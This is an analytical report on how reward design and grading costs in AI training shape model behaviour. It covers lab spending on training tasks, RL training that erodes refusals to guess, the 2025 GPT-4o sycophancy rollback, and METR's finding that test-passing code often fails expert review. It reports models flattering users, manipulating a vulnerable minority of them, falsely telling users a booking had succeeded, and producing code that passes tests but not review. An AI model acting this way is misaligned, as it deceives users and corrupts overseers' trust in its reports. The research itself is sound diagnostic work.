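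A laboratory could also test its tasks before training on them. If $240 of computing is enough to expose a useless task, the laboratory can buy the $100 tasks, discard the bad half, and spend the remaining $2,400 of computing only on the good ones. Each useful task then costs about $3,100, less than the $3,800 it would cost to use the expensive tasks without testing them first. Such a trial easily finds tasks that the model always fails or always passes. It is much less likely to find a grader that rewards a shortcut, because that grader's scores look normal. The reason to buy expensive tasks is therefore more to avoid the damage a bad grader does than to avoid wasted computing.

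The $2,400 is also uncertain. Erdil and colleagues take their figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16 for R1-Zero, which would reduce the total to $600. A laboratory gives up $15 in revenue per million tokens only if it had customers waiting for that computing.

They predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task for their most important models. Evidence from 2026 partly supports this prediction. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody used $2,000 as an example price for legal tasks but gave a range of $50 to $10,000, so cheap tasks have not disappeared. He also described a training run in which 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of computing raised a Chinese model's score on corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. The computing came to about $280 per task. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing.

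Erdil and colleagues' argument implies, though they don't discuss it, that a laboratory dividing its budget has to count the cost of producing an attempt as well as the cost of grading it. If an attempt costs $7.50, the total is $7.51 with a one-cent grade and $8.50 with a one-dollar grade. One grade costs a hundred times as much as the other, but the totals differ by only 13%, so the laboratory has little incentive to choose the cheaper grade. The incentive remains strong for short answers, which cost little to produce, and wherever a grade costs much more than the attempt. With a $350 expert grade, the total for the same $7.50 attempt is nearly 50 times as high as with a one-cent grade.

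Grading is especially expensive in laboratory science. Kourabi and Patel point out that a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, while a program can grade 64 attempts at a coding task for a trivial sum. At $500 per experiment, grading 64 attempts at a biology task would cost $32,000.

### From mathematics to office work

Demand began with mathematics and code, which were easiest to check. According to Barber and Denain's interviewees, these two fields still account for the most tasks, but the growth is now in office work, such as filing an expense report, building a table in a spreadsheet or updating a customer's record. One founder said that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that office work is both.

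Price alone doesn't seem to decide what laboratories train. Mathematics tasks are still easy to make, yet one interviewee thought that mathematics "might be shrinking", and a founder said that its tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities. Diminishing returns would explain the shift away from mathematics, but laboratories still moved to work whose results a program can check. For example, a program can check whether a customer's record has the right address, but not whether the customer felt well treated.

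When Foody asks people how much of their job involves dealing with others, most say 60% or 70%, but he guesses that only about 1% of AI evaluations measure it. Both numbers are informal, and he has an interest in them because he hopes to sell tasks with simulated coworkers. Still, most of the gap would remain even if the numbers were far off. Some evidence suggests that laboratories also spend money on work that is hard to check. Kourabi and Patel report growing demand for photography, music and design, although coding remains in greatest demand.

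Engineers who train models on small budgets openly share the same preference. Verma, who ran his experiments on one or a few graphics processors, advises readers to make a task verifiable if they can, and he chose most of the tasks in his book partly because a program could check them. One of his reasons is that a program is harder to game than a learned grader. This is sensible advice for one engineer, but when a whole industry follows it, laboratories ask whether a program can check a task before they ask whether the task is worth learning.

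The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents* describes businesses that have also returned to using programs to grade their own agents. One likely reason is that the programs have become easier to write. In Sacra's *Claude Code and Codex Power Programmatic Evals*, an operations lead at the data company Scale AI estimates that coding agents now handle 80% to 90% of such evaluations. If this estimate from one person at one company holds more widely, the fixed cost of a verifier is falling, which makes it cheaper to train agents on work that a program can check, but not on other work.

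Grading programs can be too strict as well as too lenient. Scale Labs, which compared them with AI judges, describes a task in which an agent schedules a meeting by email and calendar. An agent that succeeds but differs slightly from the expected timing or formatting gets zero, the same score as one that never tried. Training with such a grader teaches the model to match the expected form exactly, which a human colleague might not care about.

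An LLM judge with a rubric is more flexible, and its costs are split similarly. Scale Labs found that writing a good rubric for a programming task requires one of the strongest models, but a much lighter model can apply it nearly as well. Foody says that for work beyond current models' ability, even the strongest model gets perhaps half the criteria wrong, so an expert has to write them. If he is right, the fixed cost is highest for skills that models have not yet learned.

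### How much laboratories spend

The largest spending figure in circulation comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year and that laboratories' spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic was spending $90 million and that amount grew fivefold, it would reach only $450 million, less than half of what the company had discussed.

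Sellers' accounts give a firmer figure for 2026. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Model developers therefore paid this one seller about $560 million in six months. That total includes other human data and evaluations, so spending on training tasks alone was lower. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts it hires, which again shows how much of the cost is human labor.

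This figure can also be used to check Foody's sales claim that certain laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, that would cost $100 million a month, about as much as Mercor's average monthly revenue in that half-year. Orders of that size must therefore be rare, or the tasks must be much cheaper.

PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a forecast of OpenAI spending $500 million on training data in one year and $200 million in the next. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team to produce such data. That team's wages may appear elsewhere in its accounts, so the drop need not mean that OpenAI is buying less human judgment.

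These sums are small compared with the cost of computing. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder, so even a $1 billion budget for tasks would be about 3% of that. A company with this much to spend could afford many more expert graders than it uses, so money may not be the tightest limit. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was hard. One founder said that this difficulty was all that kept his company from selling more.

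New buyers may change what the market offers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced that Mercor had raised $750 million, partly to sell evaluations and training data to ordinary companies that adapt open models to their own work. A bank that trains a model for its own staff bears the consequences of careless answers itself, so it has more reason to pay for grading that measures care than a laboratory that builds general-purpose models.

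No laboratory appears to have published a breakdown of its grading budget. The known spending totals combine the cost of prompts, settings and graders, and they leave out tasks that laboratories build themselves. They also don't separate spending by the behavior it trains, so outsiders can't compare what a laboratory pays to train a model to finish a spreadsheet with what it pays to train the model to report an error in it.

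## Mathematics training and the lost habit of declining to answer

Researchers can study what happens to a behavior that nobody grades by training a small open model and testing it before and after. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) did this for the habit of saying "I don't know" in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They used reinforcement learning to train four models on mathematics problems that all had answers, then asked them questions that had none. The share of these questions that each model declined to answer fell, sometimes by more than 80%. They call this a hallucination tax, because a model that no longer declines makes up an answer.

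The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems. To make some of them unanswerable, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite them, for instance by deleting a fact that the solution needs. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. Without the condition that the numbers start with 1, many answers fit. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

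Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The refusal rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model gave exactly that reply as its final answer, so a program could measure it. The tests used 246 rewritten problems that people had checked, 600 word problems from an earlier collection, and 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens are located. On the word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before training and 8% after.

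Shi and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a point. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mix.

| Model | Declined: unanswerable mathematics | Declined: unanswerable factual questions | Right: grade-school problems | Right: competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
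| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

Three of the models learned to decline, and this carried over to factual questions. The fourth needed a mix with 30% unanswerable problems, probably because it so rarely said "I don't know" that training had almost nothing to reward. It also lost ten points on the competition problems without learning to decline, so some of the drop in scores on that test may be noise, since it has only 40 problems. The drop in accuracy was clearer with 50% unanswerable problems, where Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from about 55% to 45%.

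None of the answerable test questions were factual. A model that declines 99% of unanswerable factual questions may also decline many that it could have answered, and this experiment would not have detected that.

### Why guessing pays

Under the usual reward, a right answer gets 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering gets p on average and declining gets 0, so guessing gives a higher average reward even when p is 1%.

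Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem under the group comparison that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and two are right, ten are wrong and four are "I don't know". Each right answer gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. The update therefore makes "I don't know" less likely, just as it does a wrong answer.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs λ points, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is more than the zero for declining only when

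p > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

When a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. That threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 1, the same 16 attempts get advantages of +2.12 for right answers, +0.71 for "I don't know" and −0.71 for wrong answers, so training now encourages declining.

Shi and colleagues used no penalty, and their mix of problems sets a different threshold. If q is the chance that a problem has no answer, and p is the model's chance of solving it if it does, then declining earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q) × p. Declining therefore earns more when q is greater than p ÷ (1 + p). That means q has to exceed 50% for a problem the model is sure it can solve, but only 20% for one it would solve a quarter of the time. The reward therefore also encourages a model to give up on hard problems that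 have answers, which may explain part of the lost accuracy. Faulty data may explain another part, since reviewers found that only 87% of o3-mini's rewrites were sound.

Most public benchmarks use the same scoring as the training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests, including GPQA in science and SWE-bench in programming, that give no credit for admitting uncertainty. A laboratory that followed only these scores would see them rise as its model guessed more. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that such benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state a confidence target in the question's instructions. The paper pairs a target of 75% with a penalty of 2, although its formula gives 3.

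### How extra guesses pass for progress

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) groups the loss of refusals with other side effects it calls the "RLVR tax". A model's confidence may stop matching its accuracy (miscalibration). The model may also follow instructions less faithfully in long answers, and its longer reasoning gives attackers more to exploit and can leak private information.

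The reported figures show how guessing can look like knowledge. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 2,492. A reasoning model of the same family, trained with reinforcement learning, left only 63 unanswered. On the questions both models answered, they were right about equally often (17.4% and 17.1%). If the second model was also right on 17% of the roughly 2,400 extra questions it answered, it added about 400 right answers and 2,000 wrong ones. Its score would still be higher on a benchmark that counts only right answers.

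Reinforcement learning need not be the direct cause. Another model in the comparison learned to reason by imitating answers from DeepSeek-R1, and it left only 76 questions unanswered. DeepSeek-R1 had been through reinforcement learning, so the habit of always answering may spread through copied data. Calibration also doesn't always get worse. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for its predecessor, but its calibration improved and its accuracy on shared questions rose from 27.5% to 34.6%. Tu and colleagues accept that the tax is neither inevitable nor unique to this kind of training.

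They want anyone who reports a gain from RLVR to publish the share of questions the model declined, its accuracy on the questions that both versions of the model answered, and a measure of calibration. Both versions should get the same number of attempts, with at least three repeated runs, and researchers should check whether the test questions were in the training data. If an LLM judge graded the answers, it should score them again under differently worded prompts. The repeated runs and extra grading cost money, but counting refusals in the existing answers costs almost nothing.

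### Finding a reward that works

Models don't follow the penalty formula closely. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on grade-school word problems with several penalties for wrong answers. The model initially got 70% of its answers right, so a penalty of about 2.3 would have made answering and declining equally good. With smaller penalties, the trained model declined 1% to 3% of new problems, about as many as before training. A penalty of about 2.9 should have discouraged answers below 75% confidence, but the model's accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps and it kept answering nearly everything. With a penalty about four times the break-even value, it declined even problems it had always solved. The model seems to have learned whether to answer or decline in general more than how to judge each problem.

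*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder trade-off. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

A penalty that is too high can stop learning. Once a model declines on every attempt at a question, all its attempts score the same, so nothing in training encourages it to try answering again. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) derives this collapse mathematically and shows that the part of the training objective meant to keep a model close to its starting point can fail to prevent it.

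Another approach is to reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. The Brier score penalizes the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and says so loses 0.24 points on average. If declining counts as a wrong answer, a model that declines and states zero confidence loses nothing. This probably explains a result in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), where a Qwen model trained with a Brier reward declined about 99% of mathematics problems, up from 3%. Adding a point for each right answer fixes the incentive, because the 60% answer then earns 0.36 points on average and declining still earns nothing. *Abstention as an Action* concludes that correctness has to carry more weight in the reward than accurate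 confidence.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above 10%. They also made a quarter of the mathematics problems unanswerable. On trivia questions, the Qwen3-4B model's wrong answers fell from 66% to 19%, while its right answers rose from 34% to 41%. It had been right on only 2.7% of a harder set of factual questions, and it learned to decline almost all of them, as the 10% threshold would suggest. Another model, MiMo-7B, learned to decline much faster than it learned to answer correctly. Its wrong answers on trivia fell sharply in the first 40 steps, and most of its gain in accuracy came later.

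However, rewarding long answers that passed a fact check had side effects. The models learned to write less, and on one test Qwen3-4B made about 11 claims per answer instead of 23. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 62.5% to 55%, though MiMo-7B's rose from 49% to 67%.

Wang and colleagues found a more serious problem when they removed the instruction to say "I don't know" from the test questions. They had trained a model with the instruction in only half of its prompts, hoping that it would learn to decline without being told, but it declined none of the unanswerable questions. Shi and colleagues included the instruction in every question, so their high refusal rates may also depend on it. Wang and colleagues recommend putting it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't restore the model's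 habit of declining without being told.

A user may also want a different threshold for a medical question than for a pub quiz. Some earlier methods train a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains one model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states, and reports that the model largely keeps its general abilities.

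### How often leading models guess in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not fully right, including partial answers and refusals. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

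A high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean many errors, because a more accurate model has fewer questions left to guess on. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore about 57%. The next table applies the same arithmetic to other models and adds the score each would get if a wrong answer subtracted nine points instead of one.

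| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score, penalty of 1 | Net score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | about −30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | about 30 |

Fable 5.2 is the best choice for someone who wants any answer that is more likely right than wrong. For someone who can accept only answers with 90% confidence, Argon moves from last place to first. The last column assumes that the models give the same answers under both penalties, but a model told about the higher penalty might decline more often.

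These rates alone are not enough to identify what in a model's training caused them. A model's tendency to guess can also depend on what it learned in pretraining, its instructions and how long it reasons. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort.

Measuring the behavior may still have given laboratories more to gain from training it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The test is now one of nine in the firm's overall ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains in that ranking partly to fewer hallucinations, so a laboratory can climb the ranking by training its model to decline to answer.

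### What the repair cost

Shi and colleagues tested a fix that needed no extra training steps, because unanswerable problems replaced ordinary ones. Replacing 10% of the training set meant rewriting about 4,000 problems, which would cost $200 at an assumed five cents each. A program graded each refusal by matching a phrase, and a run with one of the larger models took about 150 GPU-hours.

Checking the rewrites probably cost more. Crowd workers couldn't reliably tell whether an olympiad problem still had an answer, so two of the researchers each reviewed 300 samples, and even they agreed only moderately with each other. At ten minutes per problem and $100 an hour, their time would be worth $10,000. This is a fixed cost and is small compared with what large laboratories spend on training data.

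Noticing the problem was harder. The training score didn't reveal it, because lucky guesses raised the score and losing the habit of declining to answer didn't lower it. Someone had to suspect that the habit was disappearing, write unanswerable questions, and compare the model's responses before and after training. Each test is cheap to run, but a laboratory has to know which of a model's many habits to test.

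Declining was also unusually easy to grade once someone thought to reward it, because a program could search for the fixed phrase "I don't know." Even a slightly more helpful refusal needs a better grader. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives 0.3 points for declining an unanswerable problem and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what information is missing, which a program can't check by matching a phrase.

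## The 2025 ChatGPT update that rewarded flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after adding users' ratings to the rewards used in training. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a behavior researchers call sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had millions of users' grades at no extra cost, and some of them rewarded sycophancy, whereas in the mathematics experiments nobody had graded the habit that disappeared.

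The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. In a test that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes to Bloomberg, someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it wrote them.

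### How the ratings entered the reward

OpenAI trains GPT-4o with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

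OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each reward signal, but a modest shift in them can be enough to reward flattery. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the primary signal by 1 point and raises its user rating by 2 points. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points. With a 60–40 split, flattery raises it by 0.2 points, and training starts to make flattering answers more likely.

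### What OpenAI knew before the release

The new model generally did well in offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no evaluation in its release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favorable results and launched the model because users in the A/B test had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

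The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers haven't improved.

Price helps explain why OpenAI had so much of this evidence and so little of any other kind. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users give a heart to about 0.1% of chatbot messages at Meta. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If each received ten answers a week and rated them at the same rate as Meta's users, OpenAI would collect 5 million ratings a week. Buying that many human judgments at Lambert's prices would cost at least $5 million. Expert testers, by contrast, spend a lot of time with each model, and the impressions they report are hard to weigh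 against a favorable statistic.

A test for sycophancy would have been cheap, but OpenAI had not yet decided that sycophancy was a reason to stop a launch. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had provided one, with its code and data, 18 months before the update. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent test with 3,298 prompts, so grading a model's answers at one cent each would cost about $33. That test's LLM judge matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 answers.

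### Why people reward agreement

Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people picked. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favored truthful answers.

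Raters sometimes choose a false answer because they can't tell that it is false. In another experiment, crowd workers without internet access compared a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception with one that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correct answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were judging someone else's misconception, whereas a ChatGPT user may hold the mistaken belief and so have another reason to prefer agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that ratings by the person who wrote the prompt therefore produce more sycophancy than ratings by someone else.

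Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of three datasets gives this some support. They measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer's lead was 10.6 percentage points in the data Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 in votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a project with paid annotators in five countries. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, the lead in Chatbot Arena rose to 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred disagreement. But the projects also used different prompts and instructions, so differences between the raters may not fully explain these results. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared in cases where the user was right.

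Even a small preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Shapira and colleagues show how this happens for an idealized form of training that raises reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. If every agreeing answer has the same reward lead over every correction, their result reduces to

share after training = p × e^(βg) ÷ (p × e^(βg) + 1 − p)

where p is the share of answers that agreed with a false claim before training, g is the reward lead, and β is the strength of the training. If people choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a standard reward model learns a lead of about 0.2. A model that starts by agreeing 20% of the time then agrees 23% of the time at a strength of 1, and 65% at a strength of 10. Without the ratings it would have stayed at 20%, so for this behavior the free grade is worse than no grade.

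*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can all lean the same way. More ratings therefore won't remove this bias, and checking whether raters agree with one another can miss it.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each of many prompts containing a mistake, they had the models score 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore also reduce sycophancy, if the reward model scores good corrections higher than agreement.

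### Experiments with user ratings

Han and colleagues tested user ratings on Meta's live chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which answers would get a heart, then used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot, with predicted hearts weighted at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

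| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety test | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly, while the user was still typing. Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase meant only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, as one would expect if people give hearts mainly for warmth.

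The harm can fall on a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In therapy-style conversations, the models learned to encourage harmful behavior in users who rewarded that encouragement, even when those users were only 2% of the total, and to behave properly with everyone else. An A/B test that reports an average could easily miss this. Standard sycophancy tests often missed it too, so running Sharma and colleagues' test might not have been enough to stop the GPT-4o update.

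Williams and colleagues found the problem hard to fix. Making safety data up to 75% of the training mix did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved scores on the standard tests. In a booking task where users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. When an LLM judge removed harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying but talked users out of the trip. Real users may be less easily swayed than simulated ones, but the booking result requires only that users can't see what the model did.

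*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of rating an assistant before the outcome is known. The researchers trained two versions of a shopping assistant on ratings from a simulated customer. The customer rated one version right after the conversation and the other after learning how the purchase had turned out. Then 200 people used one of the two assistants to shop for products with set requirements, such as a television with 8K resolution. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price.

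| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Shoppers' rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Shoppers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, shoppers rated the two assistants almost the same, so an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found nothing wrong. Yet people who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Their satisfaction was no longer significantly correlated with the value of the purchase, while satisfaction with the other assistant still was.

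### OpenAI's changes and sycophancy in newer models

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavioral problems, including personality and hallucination, as reasons to block a launch. Experts' impressions can now count against a model even when its A/B results look good. OpenAI also planned an optional early test phase for volunteers and clearer announcements of small updates. It had promised in its first account to give long-term satisfaction more weight. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, cites a document on the rollback that also describes a training reward aimed at sycophancy, which would grade that behavior separately.

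Sycophancy remained common across the industry. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model came away about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. Across the paper's experiments, people still rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted them more.

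One of OpenAI's remedies, more personalization, may increase sycophancy. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

Sycophancy also has many sources besides user ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. The table averages their results.

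| Sycophancy test | After pretraining | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Shares the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or spares the user in advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised it in only four of nine comparisons. OLMo 3's largest late increase, from 82% to 94% on shared opinions, came after preference training, in a stage that included RLVR. A verifier that checks answers to mathematics problems can't penalize flattery, but one training run isn't enough to show that RLVR caused the increase. These results don't contradict OpenAI's account, because none of the three models was trained on thumbs-up clicks from live users, and OpenAI was explaining why one version of GPT-4o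 was worse than the previous one.

All these percentages depend on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that results change substantially when the user asks a question instead of making a claim, and that many studies never check their automated judge against human opinion.

### When user ratings are worth having

Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow a developer's guidelines and may not want what users want. Only the user knows whether an explanation was clear to them or whether the suggested code ran on their computer, and no expert panel could find that out for 500 million people. Users' ratings also predict what they do. When new users gave hearts to a share of answers that was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95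 with the change in hearts from real users.

But these figures show that ratings predict whether people like a chatbot and keep using it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people were also more inclined to return to a sycophantic model, so developers can't use hearts or repeat visits to tell a useful assistant from a flattering one.

A rating is more informative once the user has seen the result. A traveler can judge a booking after the ticket arrives, and a programmer can judge a fix after running it. These ratings are harder to collect, since the developer has to ask again later and many people won't reply. For questions of taste, such as tone or length, the user can judge the response immediately, so a quick click may be enough.

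Compared with a weight of 0.3, Meta's version with a weight of 0.1 got about a third as many extra hearts and lost about a quarter as much helpfulness, and the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes. But unsafe answers rose about as much, so even with a small weight, developers need a separate check on anything users can't judge.

A developer can also use ratings to decide which conversations an expert should read. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If an expert review costs $10, reviewing 10,000 conversations with a thumbs-down would cost $100,000. The reviews would distinguish bad answers from true ones that users didn't like.

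## Software and research that pass automatic checks but fail expert review

Unlike users, software tests don't reward flattery, but they check only part of a programmer's work. A change to a program can pass every test and still be hard to read, break a feature the tests don't cover, or fix the wrong problem. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, look for such faults during review, but their time costs far more than running the tests.

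METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares automatic tests with expert review on the same code. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, took changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model solves a problem if its change passes the project's tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 of these changes, covering 95 problems. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each change, and asked them to accept it or send it back, as they would in their normal work.

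The maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the changes that passed the tests. METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If a model passes the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers would accept its work on 24%, the adjusted acceptance rate is about 35%, and the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate falls from 36 points to 25. The adjustment reduced the study's average gap from 35 points to 24. Even with the adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough.

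METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time.

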